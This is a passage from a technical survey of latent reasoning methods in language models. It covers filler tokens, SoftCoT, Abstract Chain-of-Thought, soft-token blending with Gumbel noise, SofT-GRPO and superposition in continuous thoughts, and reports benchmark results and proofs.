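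The dots help with 3SUM because the work splits into independent parts. One dot's position can add the first and second strings while another adds the first and third, and the next layer can check each sum against the rest of the list. However, all the dots go through the same fixed number of layers in parallel, so they don't let the model do more steps in sequence. A transformer with dots stays within TC⁰, the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve if their gates can take majority votes. This bound is larger than the AC⁰ in Li and colleagues' theorem because the proof allows more numerical precision. A long enough written chain can solve problems outside TC⁰. Dots should therefore be little help with the thousand cup shuffles, where each shuffle depends on the one before.

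The model also needed the right training examples to learn to use the dots. Half of its training data showed the pair sums written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than a model without dots. It also didn't learn to use dots from written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results.

Much larger models have since learned to use filler without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that chain three facts. They themselves tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without letting either write any reasoning. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi's from 18 to 36. On questions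 such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54 to 72 percent. Filler placed before the question had no effect. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained only slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

Brauer and colleagues then used the logit lens to see what the models computed at the dots. DeepSeek had to answer 1,500 questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). Typically, the first number showed up at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

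Researchers tested whether the model's answer depended on the hidden states at the dots by copying the stored attention data there from one question into another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model output it 13 percent of the time. The hidden states above the dots can therefore hold specific intermediate results, even though the dots carry no information about the problem when they enter the model. A soft thought token already carries such information when it enters.

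### SoftCoT gives a large model hints from a small one

SoftCoT leaves the main model's weights alone and has a smaller assistant prepare vectors for it. The assistant reads an instruction, the question and N copies of a placeholder token. Its last hidden states at the placeholders, h₁ to h_N, are the raw soft thoughts. A single pass produces them all, since none of them feeds into the next. The main model cannot use them directly because the two models' vectors differ in length and in how they encode information. A linear layer, called the projection, converts them:

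sᵢ = W hᵢ + b

The main model takes its own instruction, the question and the vectors s₁ to s_N as input, then generates its written reasoning and answer as usual. Xu and colleagues used four soft thoughts in their main experiments.

Training uses the usual next-token loss on the written steps and answers of worked solutions. Gradients pass back through the main model to the projection, but only W and b change, so the projection learns to produce vectors that make a correct solution more likely. With a one-billion-parameter Llama as the assistant and an eight-billion-parameter one as the main model, W has about eight million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the main model's size.

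Xu and colleagues froze the main model because fine-tuning made it worse. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.6 percent on GSM8K when it was only prompted to write out its reasoning. It scored 75.7 percent after fine-tuning on worked solutions with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and 76.1 percent after Coconut training, also with LoRA. The researchers suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages skills a model already had. Continuous thoughts were not the cause, since ordinary text training lowered the score slightly more than Coconut did.

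The table gives accuracy in percent for this Llama model and for Qwen2.5-7B. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that each require several everyday facts. The averages also include two more sets of mathematics problems and a test of reasoning about dates.

| Added before the written reasoning | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: StrategyQA | Llama: average | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: StrategyQA | Qwen: average |
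|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.6 | 65.6 | 68.2 | 83.7 | 49.7 | 70.3 |
| Placeholder tokens | 80.0 | 66.2 | 68.5 | 84.1 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| 24 tokens of text from the assistant | 80.8 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 84.9 | 52.7 | 71.6 |
| Soft thought tokens | 81.0 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 85.8 | 60.6 | 75.1 |

Placeholders alone added about 0.3 points on average, so extra positions explain little of SoftCoT's gain. The assistant's written hints accounted for more than half of the gain on Llama but less than a third on Qwen. On the newer Qwen3-8B, SoftCoT raised the GSM8K score only from 91.9 to 92.5 percent.

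It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gain comes from content specific to each question, because the projection was trained on the tasks, while the placeholders and written hints were not. The main comparison does not include a fairer test, which would train one set of vectors per task and use it for every question. The size of the assistant also hardly mattered. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 85.8 percent whether the assistant had 0.5, 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. If the vectors carried worked-out parts of the solution, a stronger assistant should have helped more. They seem to work more like a good prompt, and Xu and colleagues say that soft thoughts can't replace the written reasoning.

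### Abstract Chain-of-Thought invents new tokens

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, April 2026) introduces Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a method from IBM Research that replaces written reasoning with new tokens instead of continuous vectors. It adds 64 tokens to the vocabulary, which are labelled with letters and have no dictionary meaning. After an opening marker, the model can choose only from these tokens and a closing marker. It can end the sequence at any point, and the program ends it after 128 tokens if the model hasn't. The model then answers in ordinary text. Because the model samples each abstract token, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms work without the adjustments that continuous thoughts need.

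The new tokens start with random embeddings, so the model first learns to use them in a warm-up of three rounds, each with two phases. In the first phase, the model receives a question, a worked solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can attend to the solution, but the answer can't, so the solution can affect the answer only through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. The strings are random in the first round, and the model generates them in later rounds. In the second phase, the model generates a string from the question alone and trains on that string followed by the correct answer.

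Next, during reinforcement learning, the model generates several strings and answers for each question, another language model scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for AlpacaEval (general instructions), which uses win rate against another model, and HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents), which uses a measure of word overlap. iCoT gradually deletes written steps without replacing them.

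| Method | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | HotpotQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 (1,205) | 52.4 (322) | 51.1 (527) | 23.3 (3,981) |
| Written reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 92.6 (1,671) | 58.4 (496) | 58.1 (735) | 25.6 (9,343) |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 (142) | 46.7 (212) | 49.0 (173) | not reported |
| iCoT | 88.6 (169) | 55.3 (245) | 52.7 (136) | not reported |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 (173) | 55.9 (251) | 53.7 (174) | 20.0 (2,195) |
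| Abstract tokens, with reinforcement learning | 90.8 (144) | 60.8 (225) | 58.8 (171) | 24.4 (3,438) |

On MATH500, the full method used 11.6 times fewer tokens than written reasoning and scored 1.8 points lower. With the larger Qwen3-32B, it used 11 times fewer tokens and the gap was only 0.4 points. Ramji and colleagues describe these as savings in reasoning tokens, but the counts include the text of the answer. This matters most on AIME. The abstract stretch can't exceed 128 tokens, so about 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens must be ordinary text, and the model may well be doing much of its reasoning in that text. Ramji and colleagues also turned off Qwen's built-in thinking mode, which produces much longer chains, so the comparison is with a fairly short form of written reasoning.

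The abstract tokens are more than filler. Shuffling their order cut accuracy on MATH500 from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, and keeping only the first 32 cut it to 84.6. Scores also rose as the vocabulary grew from one token to 64, then levelled off or fell. A string built from a single token is much like a row of dots, so the rise suggests that the choice of tokens matters. But iCoT, which uses no abstract tokens, did about as well as the warm-up alone, so part of the improvement comes from training the model to do without written steps. The full method's lead over iCoT also includes gains from reinforcement learning, which iCoT did not get.

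These results show that a model can reason in discrete tokens that people can't read, and they suggest that large savings don't require continuous vectors as inputs. A choice among 64 tokens carries at most log₂(64) = 6 bits, about a third of what an ordinary token can carry and a tiny fraction of what fits in a hidden state. The model still computes a full hidden state at every abstract token, and later positions can attend to it, as with dots. Ramji and colleagues did not include Coconut or CODI in their main comparisons, so the results don't show that abstract tokens beat continuous thoughts.

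## What happens when a model is fed a blend of words instead of one word?

A soft token is an average of the embeddings of the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Every language model already has an embedding table and computes next-token probabilities, so making soft tokens doesn't require the trained projection that SoftCoT needs or the retrained model that Coconut needs. *Soft Thinking*, which Zhen Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, feeds soft tokens to existing reasoning models in place of single tokens while they reason. The final answer is still ordinary text.

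### How to average words

When the program picks one token, the next input contains nothing about the runners-up. A soft token keeps them in proportion:

soft token = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate and eᵢ is its embedding. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and two-dimensional embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The soft token is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 1) = (0.7, 0.4). Picking the most likely candidate would have given (1, 0).

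The program drops the unlikely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. Zhang's team got the best results by keeping 15 tokens for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and 10 for two DeepSeek models. The reasoning ends when the closing marker becomes the most likely token.

Most soft tokens are close to ordinary ones, because the model usually puts most of the probability on one next token. In one of the team's examples, a model worked out 43 × 34. The probabilities spread out while it was choosing how to proceed, such as whether to multiply by 4 or by 30 first. During the calculations themselves, nearly all the probability was on one token.

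The argument for averaging tokens is that it approximates the probability of reaching a given answer. Calculating that probability exactly would require following every possible next token, finding the answer's probability in each case, and averaging the results. Soft Thinking averages the tokens first and runs the model once. The two calculations agree only if the answer's probability changes linearly with the input, which is not generally true of a transformer. Soft Thinking repeats this approximation at every step, and researchers dispute whether a model given a blend really follows several paths.

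### Why the model can start repeating itself

A model receives only single-token embeddings in training, so a blend is an unfamiliar input. If the blend leads to a slightly odd prediction, the next blend comes from that prediction and may be odder still. Over thousands of steps, the model can start repeating itself and continue until it reaches the length limit. The procedure also has no randomness that might break the loop.

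Zhang's team added the Cold Stop rule to deal with this. At each step the program computes the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The entropy is about 0.90 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and about 0.06 for 0.99 and 0.01. If the entropy stays below a threshold for enough steps in a row, the program inserts the closing marker and the model has to answer. The team tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 and runs of 128 to 1,024 steps. A model that is repeating itself tends to assign a very high probability to its next token, so both loops and finished reasoning can trigger the rule.

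The table shows QwQ-32B's accuracy in percent on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Input during the reasoning | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, as in Coconut but without training | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain average of the five likeliest tokens | 6.66 | 7.49 |
| Soft tokens without Cold Stop | 73.33 | 56.98 |
| Soft tokens with Cold Stop | 83.33 | 62.72 |
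| Ordinary sampled text | 76.88 | 62.00 |

The hidden state fails because models of this size usually have separate matrices for input and output, so their hidden states are not in the form the first layer was trained to take as input. The plain average fails because it gives an unlikely word as much weight as the most likely one.

Without its stopping rule, Cold Stop, the soft-token method did worse than ordinary text on both tests. Its lead therefore depended on a rule that was not applied to ordinary text.

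### The first results and a retest

On four math and science tests, Soft Thinking raised the average accuracy of three models by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and their correct answers used 11.6 to 22.4 percent fewer tokens. On three coding tests, it raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points and used 16 to 19 percent fewer tokens.

These gains are less reliable than they look. About two-thirds of QwQ's average gain in mathematics and science came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The team also tried 16 combinations of Cold Stop settings and reported the best.

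*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, by a group at Baidu, retested the method on three 32-billion-parameter models. Soft tokens lowered each model's average accuracy over eight tests by between 2.3 and 6.4 points. The group seems to have run the method without Cold Stop. Its LiveCodeBench score for QwQ, 57.71 percent, is close to the 56.98 in the table above.

The Baidu group traced the loss to the models' tendency to follow the most likely word in each blend, which makes the method behave much like always picking that word. That tends to produce generic, repetitive text. *The Illusion of Superposition* (2026) likewise found that replacing a blend with its most likely word barely changed a model's internal states.

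### Putting randomness back

Ordinary sampling sometimes picks the second or third choice, which gives a model a way off its most obvious path. The Baidu group restored this by adding random numbers to the log-probabilities before averaging:

weight of token i = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ), divided by the sum of these terms over all candidates

Each gᵢ comes from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The temperature τ sets how evenly the weight spreads. With this noise, token i has the highest noisy score with probability exactly pᵢ, so the method turns into ordinary sampling as τ approaches zero.

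In the three-word example, suppose the noise is 0, 1 and 0.5. The second word now has the highest score. With τ = 0.5, the weights become 0.34, 0.63 and 0.03, and the soft token moves from (0.7, 0.4) to about (0.37, 0.66). With τ = 0.1, about 96 percent of the weight goes to the second word, so the result is almost an ordinary token.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the eight tests.

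| Model | Ordinary sampling | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

The noise recovered all the lost accuracy and added 0.4 to 1.1 points over ordinary sampling. The group tried seven noise temperatures before choosing 0.5 but only one setting for ordinary sampling, so tuning may explain some of this lead.

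### Why reinforcement learning needs the noise

Many reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at each question and favours those whose reward is above the group's average.

If the inputs are fixed averages, every attempt at a question goes through the same reasoning and will nearly always reach the same answer. The rewards then all equal the average, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) argues that this lack of exploration limits reinforcement learning with Soft Thinking. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) identifies a second obstacle: soft tokens, like continuous thoughts, have no sampling probability for the algorithm to adjust. A workable method has to make attempts differ and provide the probability of each one.

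Jain and Rappazzo (2025), in *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, tried two ways of doing this, which they call mixture-of-tokens generation. One takes the most likely tokens and draws random weights for them, centred on their probabilities. The other samples a few different tokens, usually two, and weights them by probability. If it sampled the first and third words of the example, their weights would be 0.6/0.7 and 0.1/0.7, or about 0.86 and 0.14. Sampling more words covers more options but makes the blends in different attempts more alike.

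Calculating the exact probability of drawing a particular set of words takes a lot of computation. Jain and Rappazzo train on one token from each blend for the random weights, and on both tokens for the sampled pairs, where they approximate the probability of the whole chain.

They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on ten kinds of computer-generated puzzle. At least one of the two methods beat ordinary GRPO on seven of the ten. The table shows some of the largest differences, in percent correct, when training used ten attempts per question.

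| Puzzle | Ordinary GRPO | Random weights | Sampled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple integration | 43.6 | 57.5 | 73.8 |
| Family relationships | 43.2 | 47.0 | 55.7 |
| Graph colouring | 25.2 | 36.1 | 23.2 |
| Number sequences | 61.0 | 38.9 | 50.7 |
| Self-referring statements | 30.4 | 24.5 | 16.2 |

On integration, sampled pairs reached 59.3 percent with five attempts per question, well above ordinary GRPO with ten. Jain and Rappazzo suspect that the last two puzzles need exact steps and that blending disturbs them. On GSM8K and MATH500, random weights gained only one or two percent, so the large gains may not extend beyond particular puzzles.

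### Noise on the vector

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, from Meta, leaves the averaging alone and adds Gaussian noise to the finished soft token. The noise is about a third as large as a typical embedding. Its bell curve supplies the missing probability. If the model received the noisy vector v and the soft token without noise is s, then

log p(v) = −‖v − s‖²/(2σ²) + constant

where σ is the size of the noise. The probability is high when v is close to s. After a successful attempt, training adjusts the model so that its soft tokens move towards the noisy vectors it actually received. This costs little more than ordinary training and allowed chains of up to 512 soft tokens, compared with six continuous thoughts in Coconut.

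The team trained Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters on mathematics, using ordinary tokens, soft tokens or fuzzy tokens (single-word embeddings plus noise). They measured accuracy on one attempt and pass@32, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. Results varied, but the three methods were broadly similar on one attempt, while soft and fuzzy training usually scored higher on pass@32.

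For example, the team trained a three-billion-parameter Llama on MATH and tested it on MATH500. When the model chose the most likely token at each step, it scored 49.1 percent after ordinary training, 48.5 after fuzzy training and 44.5 after soft training. Pass@32 was 78.7, 81.5 and 82.2 percent, respectively. Before any of this training, pass@32 was 82.0 percent, so ordinary training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, while soft training mostly preserved it.

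In one case, ordinary training on GSM8K cut an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH500 from 44.4 to 20.2 percent, while soft training on the same questions left it nearly unchanged at 44.7 percent.

All these scores come from models writing ordinary text at test time, which is also how models trained with soft or fuzzy blends did best. Adding blends to a normally trained model did not help. The rough parity between training methods on one attempt depends on always choosing the most likely token. With random sampling, the soft-trained Llama scored 38.9 percent on MATH500, against 47.8 percent for the normally trained one.

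Soft tokens may therefore be more useful for training than for reasoning. *Soft Teacher Forcing* mixes them with the embeddings of the correct text during supervised training, and the finished model writes ordinary tokens.

### Noise on the word scores

*SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding noise to the blended vector makes the training signal unclear. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so many different blends of words produce the same vector. If the noise leads to a correct answer, the algorithm can't determine which word should get more weight. The noise may also produce a vector that no blend of words could.

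Their method adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities, as the Baidu group did, and records the noisy scores. During training, it asks how likely the updated model would be to produce those same scores. If r is the recorded score of a word and p is the word's probability under the updated model, the log-probability of the score is

−(r − log p) − exp(−(r − log p))

The algorithm adds this up over the candidates. When an attempt succeeds, the update shifts probability towards the words that the noise had pushed up. In the earlier example, the second and third words would gain probability and the first would lose it. SofT-GRPO can reinforce several words per step, while ordinary GRPO reinforces one.

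Zheng and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics questions. Compared with ordinary GRPO, SofT-GRPO raised average accuracy on one attempt by 0.13 points and pass@32 by 2.19 points.

The type of noise mattered much more. The smallest model averaged 61.4 percent on one attempt with Gumbel noise, 56.8 percent with random weights, and 53.8 percent with Gaussian noise, though this test added the Gaussian noise to the probabilities rather than to the finished vector.

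However, Zheng and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1, so most of these soft tokens were nearly single words. When they raised it to 0.25, training collapsed, probably because the inputs were too far from the embeddings the model was trained on.

### Learning a new set of codes

Every method so far builds its blends from the ordinary vocabulary. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Yandex and T-Tech, August 2026) introduced Soft Latent Thinking, which gives the model a smaller set of latent codes to reason with. One matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each code. After Gumbel noise and averaging, a second matrix turns the weighted codes into the next input. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model has 12,288 codes and a three-billion-parameter Llama has 24,576, compared with a vocabulary of about 150,000.

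The codes start as copies of the words most common in mathematical text. Reinforcement learning with the SofT-GRPO formula then changes them, so they no longer have to match any word. The reasoning ends when the input points in nearly the same direction as the closing marker's embedding.

The table compares the methods on five sets of mathematics problems. Scores are average percentages, and lengths are average tokens or latent steps per question.

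| Training and type of reasoning | Qwen 1.5B: one attempt | Qwen 1.5B: pass@32 | Qwen 1.5B: length | Llama 3B: one attempt | Llama 3B: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, ordinary text | 58.1 | 83.2 | 10,033 | 25.8 | 56.3 |
| GRPO, ordinary text | 61.3 | 82.4 | 5,298 | 32.6 | 55.3 |
| SofT-GRPO, soft tokens | 61.4 | 85.2 | 6,517 | 32.8 | 57.1 |
| Soft Latent Thinking, learned codes | 57.3 | 86.2 | 6,073 | 26.6 | 60.7 |

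Soft Latent Thinking had the best pass@32 on both models, but on one attempt it did little better than the untrained Llama and slightly worse than the untrained Qwen. The same trade-off appeared in a single untuned run on the larger Qwen3.5-9B. On AIME 2024, the share of problems that model solved on one attempt fell from 76.4 to 68.4 percent, while pass@32 stayed at 93.3 percent and the average response length fell from about 23,300 to 9,300.

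The new codes themselves may not contribute much. When the researchers replaced them with soft tokens from the full vocabulary and kept the rest of the trained Qwen model, pass@32 on AIME 2024 stayed at 80.0 percent and accuracy on one attempt rose slightly, from 28.7 to 29.5 percent. The codes also suit only the kind of text they came from. On a programming test, the model scored 54.0 percent with them and 70.0 percent without.

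Scoring fewer options cuts the computation in the output step by a factor of about five. But most of the computation happens in the layers below it, so generation became only about 5 percent faster overall.

### Small moves between word embeddings

A written chain of thought can also be seen as a path, with each word's embedding as a stop along the way. Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, train a small added layer to predict the move from one stop to the next:

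next input = previous input + g(h)

Here h is the hidden state and g is the added layer. In the example with two-number embeddings, moving from the first word to the second means adding (−1, 1). If the layer predicts (−0.8, 0.9) instead, the next input is (0.2, 0.9), which is close to the second word's embedding but not equal to it. Training penalises such errors less at later steps, so the path can drift away from the text.

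The model makes a fixed number of these moves, then continues in ordinary text. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 10,000 worked solutions. On MATH500, the larger model's correct answers had a median length of about 2,000 tokens after ordinary training. With 10 or 20 latent moves first, the median was about 350 steps in total. With 10 latent moves, the median time per problem fell from 45.7 to 8.6 seconds.

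The benefit depends on how much the model may write. With a limit of 512 steps, the ordinary version solved almost no problems because it ran out of steps before it finished reasoning, while the version with 10 latent moves solved over 40 percent. With a limit of 4,096, the ordinary version did as well and often better.

Kumar and colleagues think the moves carry the model past the early part of its reasoning. When they switched the moves off in the same trained model, its correct answers to GSM8K problems had a median length of about 1,000 tokens. With 5 or 10 moves, the median was under 200. The moves clearly trigger the shorter answers, but perhaps not by doing the missing reasoning. In training, the model learned to write only the final answer after latent moves, so the moves may partly act as a cue to stop reasoning and write that answer.

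The inputs also stay close to words only briefly. By the tenth move, they were almost at right angles to the embeddings of the words at the matching points in a written solution. The words nearest to the inputs appeared in the next stretch of that solution less than 0.3 percent of the time.

### How much is left over ordinary sampling

Without training, soft tokens with well-chosen noise beat ordinary sampling by at most about one point. After reinforcement learning, they have almost no lead on a single attempt, and their main remaining advantage is a higher pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. This is useful when a tool such as a proof checker or a program's test suite can identify a correct attempt.

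When no such check is available, a common approach is to take the most frequent answer. Zheng and colleagues tried this with 32 attempts by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model scored 75.5 percent after training with SofT-GRPO and 70.9 after ordinary GRPO, but the original model, writing ordinary text with no extra training, scored 75.4.

How much SofT-GRPO shortens reasoning also depends on what it is compared with. Ordinary GRPO nearly halved the length of this model's reasoning while improving its accuracy. SofT-GRPO's chains were 23 percent longer than GRPO's, and its single-attempt accuracy was a tenth of a point higher.

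## Can one vector hold several lines of reasoning at once?

A written reasoning step commits the model to one option. If the model writes that it will try B, the next pass continues from B, and if C was the right choice, the model has to detect the mistake and go back. A continuous thought need not commit to one option, because the sum of two vectors can carry information from both. Researchers call this superposition, which *The Illusion of Superposition* defines as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations. Researchers also use the word for the separate idea that a network can pack many features into few dimensions.

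Proponents of latent reasoning usually suggest something stronger, that each pass extends all the candidates together and that the final answer depends on this parallel work. A model can meet the definition without doing any of that. For example, if a model assigns similar probabilities to a round and a curly bracket as the next token, its hidden state encodes two candidates, but the model isn't exploring two solutions.

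Suppose a model has to decide whether E can be reached from A in a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E. A model that writes out its reasoning has to pick a branch. If it picks B, it reaches D, a dead end, and must go back to C before it finds E. With superposition, the first thought would mix B and C, and the second would mix D and E. The model would then only have to check whether E is in the mix. This level-by-level method is called breadth-first search.

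The number of steps that continuous thoughts could save grows quickly with the number of branches. If every point leads to two new ones, 2,046 points lie within ten steps of the start, and a written chain of thought might visit nearly all of them in the worst case. Ten continuous thoughts could cover them all, if a vector can hold enough points at once.

### Coconut's apparent breadth-first search

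Hao and colleagues looked for this kind of search in Coconut's answers to ProsQA, their test about chains of invented categories. They ended the latent reasoning early, so the model had to write out the remaining steps, and recorded the probability of each category it might write first.

In one problem, a character called Alex belongs to four categories. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", one of Alex's other three categories. A search that followed only the most probable category at each step would have continued from "lempus", so the model seemed to have kept "grimpus" as an option.

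Across the test set, the probability was usually spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. The model judged categories more accurately when they were close to the end of a chain. Hao and colleagues concluded that Coconut benefits from delaying its choice until the options are easier to judge.

However, any language model that is unsure of its next word spreads probability over several candidates, so the spread doesn't show that the thoughts carried those candidates forward. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on Coconut's curriculum with fixed placeholder tokens in place of continuous thoughts.

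### A network designed to search every branch

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with only two layers can search this way. Three of its authors also wrote the Coconut paper. In the task it studies, the prompt lists the links of a graph, then two possible destinations and a starting point. The model has to name the one destination that can be reached from the starting point.

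They chose the network's weights by hand so that the thought after c steps is

t_c = (sum of the embeddings of all points in V_c) / √|V_c|

Here V_c is the set of points reachable from the start within c steps, and |V_c| is the number of points in it. Dividing by the square root keeps the vector's length at one.

In the first layer, attention copies each link's two endpoints to the position of the marker that ends that link in the prompt. In the second layer, attention compares the current thought with the starting point of every link. All links that start from a point in the current thought's mix match at once, and the layer adds the points they lead to. A feed-forward step then removes the small amount of noise attention leaves and gives the remaining points equal weight.

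The search in the example begins with A, which matches the links to B and C, so the first thought is (A + B + C)/√3. That thought matches all four links, so the second thought is (A + B + C + D + E)/√5. Suppose the other possible destination is F, which has no link from any of these points. The network compares the second thought with both destinations and gets 1/√5 (about 0.45) for E and zero for F, so it answers E.

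The vector holds the set of points the search has reached, including earlier ones, but not the routes between them, so it doesn't hold several complete lines of reasoning. For example, the second thought alone doesn't show that the search reached E through C.

The network needs at most as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of links on a shortest path between two connected points. The best known method for written reasoning in a fixed-depth transformer takes on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of points. For a graph with 100 points, that means at most 99 thoughts, compared with roughly 10,000 written steps.

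Nobody has shown that written reasoning needs n² steps. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, describe n² as a lower bound, but Zhu and colleagues present it only as the best known result and leave a lower bound to future work. The advantage of continuous reasoning also depends on branching, because a written chain can follow the links if every point has only one outgoing link.

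The proof assumes that all token embeddings are at right angles to each other, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. A model with 150,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions can't meet this condition exactly. Every point in the graph also needs its own token. However, one set of weights works for every graph up to a chosen size, and the proof uses the same kinds of position encoding as real models.

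The team then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems that take three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, it answered almost every problem correctly. With written reasoning, it scored about 75 percent and a 12-layer model scored 83 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent.

In the trained model, the first thought gave an average attention score of 2.12 to links from reachable points and 0.04 to other links, as the theory predicts. By the fourth thought, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while links on the correct path scored 2.23. The trained model therefore starts with a broad search and gradually gives more weight to the correct path, whereas the hand-built network weights all points equally.

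### Can training find such a solution?

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, studied whether training would find such weights in a simplified network. They assumed that the first layer already copies the links correctly and that the earlier thoughts are already good mixes. They also replaced the usual attention formula with a linear one. With all points treated alike, the network then has only one number left to learn for the search. This is μ, the strength with which a thought attends to links that start from points in its mix:

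new weight of a point = its old weight + μ × (total old weight of the points that link to it)

If μ is zero, the search never moves. If μ is very large, points with many incoming links crowd out the others. Suppose B and C in the example also both linked to a point G. G would gain twice as much weight as D or E. With a large μ, that difference would be large, and converting the weights to probabilities would put nearly all the probability on G.

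Coconut's training shows the model one correct path for each problem. The team proved that μ then rises and levels off, as long as the correct next point has fewer incoming links than the most linked-to point. The model doesn't become certain of one branch because the number of incoming links doesn't indicate which branch is right. It therefore keeps several branches open, even though each training example contains only one path. When the team instead rewarded the model for naming any reachable point, μ grew without limit.

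*Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language model theory, reports a 2026 proof of a similar trade-off, in which high certainty helps a latent reasoner carry out steps precisely but inhibits exploration.

In a two-layer model trained from scratch, the preference for the right links levelled off after about 125 passes through the training data. The pattern then extended to third and fourth thoughts, even though the model had not yet trained with more than two. The finished model scored 96.2 percent.

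Gu and Fu add that training has to guide the intermediate steps. They studied a network that performs one search step per layer, and proved that correcting only the final state isn't enough. The training signal weakens on its way back to the earlier layers, and learning stalls before those layers reach superposition. For a three-step search, they measured how closely the final state matched an ideal equal mix, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was 0.37 when they corrected only the final state and 0.69 when they corrected every step, close to their theoretical predictions of 0.35 and 0.71.

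Their step-by-step training gives the network every point it should have reached, which is much more information than Coconut's training data contain. Still, the result is consistent with Coconut gaining nothing on ProsQA when trained without its staged curriculum.

### What ordinary models do with a blend

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (August 2025) tested whether QwQ-32B follows more than one of the words blended into a soft token. The model had not been trained with soft tokens.

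The researchers collected nearly a million reasoning steps on competition mathematics problems. At each step, they ran the model separately on the soft token, its most likely word and its second most likely word, then compared the resulting predictions. At nearly every step, the soft token produced almost the same predictions as the most likely word. Its predictions often had almost nothing in common with those produced by the second most likely word.

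Most soft tokens are close to a single word, which partly explains this result. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* also describes a harder test, in which the researchers chose steps where the two words led to different continuations and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They used the logit lens to track which continuations appeared in each layer. Both words' continuations grew stronger over the first two or three layers. After that, the first word's became dominant and the second's faded, so the model began to process both but kept only one.

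The next soft token then comes from a prediction that already favours the first word, which reinforces the same path. The researchers call this the "Greedy Pitfall". When they joined the most likely word from each step, the resulting text was much closer than ordinary sampled reasoning to what the model writes when it always picks the most likely word.

They recovered the lost accuracy in their benchmark tests with Gumbel noise. In further tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the noise also raised the chance of solving a MATH500 problem at least once in several attempts. But it only changes which word dominates a blend, so it makes attempts more varied without making the model follow several paths within a single attempt. The researchers doubt that reinforcement learning alone can produce parallel reasoning, and suggest new architectures or pretraining on several future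 tokens at once.

*The Illusion of Superposition*, from April 2026, used a similar intervention. Every 50 steps of a soft-token chain, the researchers ran the model twice, once with the current soft token and once with only its most likely word, keeping everything earlier in the chain the same. They compared the hidden states from the two runs at five layers. The average cosine similarity was 0.996 for QwQ-32B and 0.998 for a smaller Qwen model, where 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction.

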